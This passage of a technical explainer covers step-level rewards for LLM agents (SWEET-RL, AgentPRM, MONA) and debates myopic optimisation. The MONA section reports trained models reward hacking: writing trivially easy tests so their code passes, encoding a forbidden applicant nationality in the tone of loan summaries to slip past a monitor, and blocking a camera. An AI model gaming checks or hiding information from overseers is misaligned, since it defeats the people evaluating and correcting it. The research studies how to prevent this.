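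Training first uses pairs of recorded attempts at the same task. The Bradley-Terry loss compares their total advantages, as in the regret account of human choice, but the attempt with the higher final reward is treated as preferred, instead of a person choosing between them. A turn's advantage is the average log-ratio of its tokens under a second language model. This model is also given the reference solution, so the advantage can reflect whether a question was about a detail the agent needed.

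The agent then writes 16 possible next turns for each recorded history, and the advantage model ranks them. DPO trains the agent to prefer turns in the top half to those in the bottom half. All 16 turns follow the same history, so any constant the advantage model adds for that history cancels. This stage never sums the advantages.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|
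| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful attempts | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole attempts | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL with a separate numerical output layer | 36.2% |
| SWEET-RL without averaging over tokens | 3.6% |

SWEET-RL matched GPT-4o's 40.4%, but its lead over ordinary DPO depended on the reference solution. Without it, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO on whole attempts. It also did worse with only 3,000 recorded attempts to learn from. Estimating advantages for each turn isn't enough to improve training if the estimates are poor.

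Oh and colleagues compute the log-ratio between an agent that has already been through reinforcement learning and an earlier version of the same model, so they don't need to train an advantage model. They prove that this log-ratio is the regularised advantage, even when the environment is unpredictable, provided the agent is optimal for its training objective. As with DPO, though, the log-ratios in such an environment don't add up to the total reward minus a constant.

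They used the log-ratios to choose one of eight attempts at each task. Averaged over four benchmarks, this raised a Gemma model's success rate from 33.1% with a random choice to 38.8%, and a Qwen model's from 54.7% to 62.1%. Most of the gain came from a shopping benchmark and an airline customer-service benchmark. On the other two, the chosen attempt did no better than a single attempt that always used the most probable token. They picked the best way to combine the log-ratios for each task, although a single rule for all tasks also beat the other methods.

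In a further test, the researchers trained an agent themselves, so they knew the true reference model. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where each move has a predictable result, the log-ratios picked a successful attempt for every puzzle. In FrozenLake, where an intended move succeeds only 80% of the time, the log-ratios did better than random choice but fell far short of picking a successful attempt every time. An advantage depends on the expected result of a decision, so it doesn't reflect whether the agent then slipped on the ice.

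### Process reward models for agents

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) treats a step score explicitly as an action value. The method, called AgentPRM, repeats three stages:

1. The current agent attempts many tasks. For each action it took in each state, AgentPRM averages the discounted returns that followed.
2. A process reward model learns to predict these averages.
3. The agent trains to raise the predicted score, with a KL penalty for moving away from its previous version.

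Each round applies the policy improvement described earlier to one turn at a time. Because the action value already includes later rewards, the third stage doesn't add scores across turns. The next round collects new attempts, so the score reflects the agent's updated behaviour.

Choudhury tested this on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 64.9% of unfamiliar tasks at the start, then 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% after successive rounds of training. Using the process reward model to choose among 16 possible actions at each turn raised the final success rate to 91.0%.

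The score from a frozen process reward model became misleading within a single round. With a model trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while the predicted score kept rising. Choudhury trained several process reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the agent began to exploit them, but all their scores rose together.

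Choudhury also tried training a model on comparisons between actions in the same state. Such a model learns only the difference between action values, as chat reward models do, and it worked about as well as one that predicts the values themselves. The comparison dataset was smaller because few states came up often enough to provide two different actions.

When there are no outcome rewards, a developer can learn action values from an expert's demonstrations. An action's reward equals its value minus the discounted value of the next action, and Choudhury's InversePRM trains a model so that this difference is high for the expert's actions and low for the agent's. With 10,000 demonstrations, InversePRM reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, compared with 63.4% for imitating the expert.

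Another project called *AgentPRM* (2025) also predicts action values, which it calls promise. It argues that a step's score should also reflect progress, meaning how the step relates to the ones around it.

Potential-based shaping lets a developer add up step scores without changing which behaviour is best. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write a function that estimates how far a robot has got with its task. The reward is the discounted change in this estimate, plus a bonus for success. On two difficult tasks where competing methods succeeded less than 15% of the time, the robot succeeded nearly every time.

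### MONA: forecasts without look-ahead

All these designs try to get more reward from the environment. If the reward has a flaw, better credit assignment can help the agent exploit it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting what the agent can learn from later rewards, particularly to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later.

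MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions to maximise

immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

immediate reward + overseer's approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. Training never passes a later reward back to an earlier action.

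Knox and colleagues suggested that chatbot developers may be training on a forecast of the future without knowing it. With MONA, developers train on such a forecast deliberately, to keep the agent from learning strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

The researchers tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were correct, and the model was rewarded when its code passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

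In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA model didn't write simple tests too, since they were correct. Lindner replied that the rater probably also gave higher ratings to more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had rated all correct tests equally, MONA would have given the model no reason to choose or avoid simple ones. The result therefore depends partly on the overseer rating the better action at least slightly higher.

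In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, so it did not get the extra reward that came from breaking the rule.

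The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box in the hole. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box to push both boxes in and collect two rewards. With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, some planning lengths gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

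These experiments show how the method works, but the language model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three settings to contain a hack.

MONA also gives up legitimate performance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players until they understood that it was brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would not have approved it. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think monitoring and fixing reward hacks is a better option. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that lists the expected answer for each test.

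### Why better estimates can bring the hack back

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan task with a measured outcome. After each summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the resulting reward served as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed the hint.

This approval was a direct estimate of the summary's action value for the frozen model, much like the targets in AgentPRM. The hack returned because hiding the nationality led to more reward. When the reward is flawed, an accurate value estimate is also high for actions that exploit the flaw.

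*RLHS*, by contrast, found that chatbots became more honest when evaluators saw outcomes before giving feedback. Those outcomes exposed false claims, whereas the outcome measure in the loan task rewarded the forbidden behaviour. Judging by outcomes helps when they are more trustworthy than the evaluator's forecast, and MONA is intended for cases where they are less so.

There are also options in between. The most cautious overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. A less restrictive one assumes the agent will continue and predicts how useful the action will be. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second kind of approval to be the right choice in many cases. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders who noticed a hack might correctly predict a high reward without reporting the problem.

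### Can approval be converted into reward?

Critics of myopic training argue that it offers no inherent protection, because any approval function can be turned into a reward function that makes the same behaviour optimal:

reward = approval of the action − γ × highest approval available in the next state

This is the Bellman equation for Q*, rearranged, with approval in place of Q*. It holds if γ is below 1 or the task has a fixed maximum length. In the example of the ambiguous question, perfect approval is 0.9 for asking and 1.0 for answering once the question is clear. With no discounting, the formula gives asking a reward of 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, which is the true reward. An agent may have to think ahead in the same way to do well on either approval or reward.

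The critics also object that approval is harder to give than a reward based on outcomes. If an agent sends an email, a developer using ordinary reinforcement learning can wait for the reply before giving a reward, but an approver has to judge the email immediately. To train an agent that finds new strategies, the approver may need to understand those strategies first.

Defenders accept that approval can be converted into reward but question the relevance of this, because real feedback contains errors. They argue that small errors in reward can make disastrous plans optimal, since the agent searches for any sequence of actions that collects the mistaken reward. Small errors in approval are less likely to have this effect, because many separate judgements would have to favour the same bad plan. They add that the conversion makes the agent work out which actions led to success, even though the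 approver had already done so.

Approval protects against errors shared by all the actions in a state, but not against errors that favour the wrong action. In the running example, if an error adds 0.15 to the score of every action in the clarified state, answering has an approval of 1.15 and asking again has 1.05, so the assistant still answers. With summed rewards, the same error means each repeated question earns 0.05 instead of −0.1, so the assistant gains by asking forever. But if the error affects only asking again, its approval becomes 1.05, compared with 1.0 for answering, and both methods fail.

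The critics' best reply is that errors in approval may have a common cause. An approver who overestimates how good an outcome would be will approve every step towards it. Filan describes an example from Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. The approver imagines how the book will continue and approves the first paragraph because they find the imagined propaganda persuasive or expect it to sell. The agent is then approved for starting a manipulative plan, although no later reward influenced its training.

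Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval of its current action. They prove only that, under their causal model, the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. This protection is useful when a hack's first steps look strange or unhelpful, but much less useful when they look like good work.

The conversion holds mathematically, but whether people's errors do less harm when they give approval instead of rewards has to be tested. MONA's experiments didn't test this, because the approval came from language models and programmed functions. A direct test would compare the behaviour of agents trained on the same long tasks, some with human rewards and others with human approval.

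### Before reusing a chat reward model

A reward model's success in chat isn't enough to justify using it to score an agent's actions. Oh and colleagues tested WildReward-8B, a reward model trained on real interactions with users, by having it choose among eight attempts. Its choices succeeded 33.1% of the time with the Gemma agent and 54.8% with the Qwen agent, almost exactly as often as random choices.

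The developer first needs to find out what the labels measured. Some annotators may have judged only whether an answer was clear and complete, while others may have tried to predict its later effects. One way to check the reward model is to collect pairs of actions where one looks better at first and the other is more useful in the end, such as submitting a polished but untested fix and running the tests first. If the model consistently scores the untested fix higher, its score is a poor guide to action value. If it scores running the tests higher, the developer still has to check that it isn't just rewarding signs of caution.

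To combine scores from different steps, a developer also needs the zero point to be comparable across states. Training on chat comparisons leaves the zero point arbitrary for each prompt, and each step in an agent's task is effectively a new prompt. SWEET-RL avoids this problem by ranking several possible actions at the same step.

Whether to add up the scores then depends on what they are. Training should sum rewards over the task, and it can also sum advantages if their zero point is right. It should use action values to guide the choice at each step, or use differences between them.

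Finally, a value or an advantage depends on who will act next. A labeller may have imagined an expert finishing the task, while the agent being trained often fails at the next step. The developer can test for this by letting the current agent continue from a sample of scored actions in a sandbox and comparing its success rates with the scores. The test needs repeating as training changes the agent, because even a score fitted to the agent's earlier behaviour can become misleading, as happened in ALFWorld.
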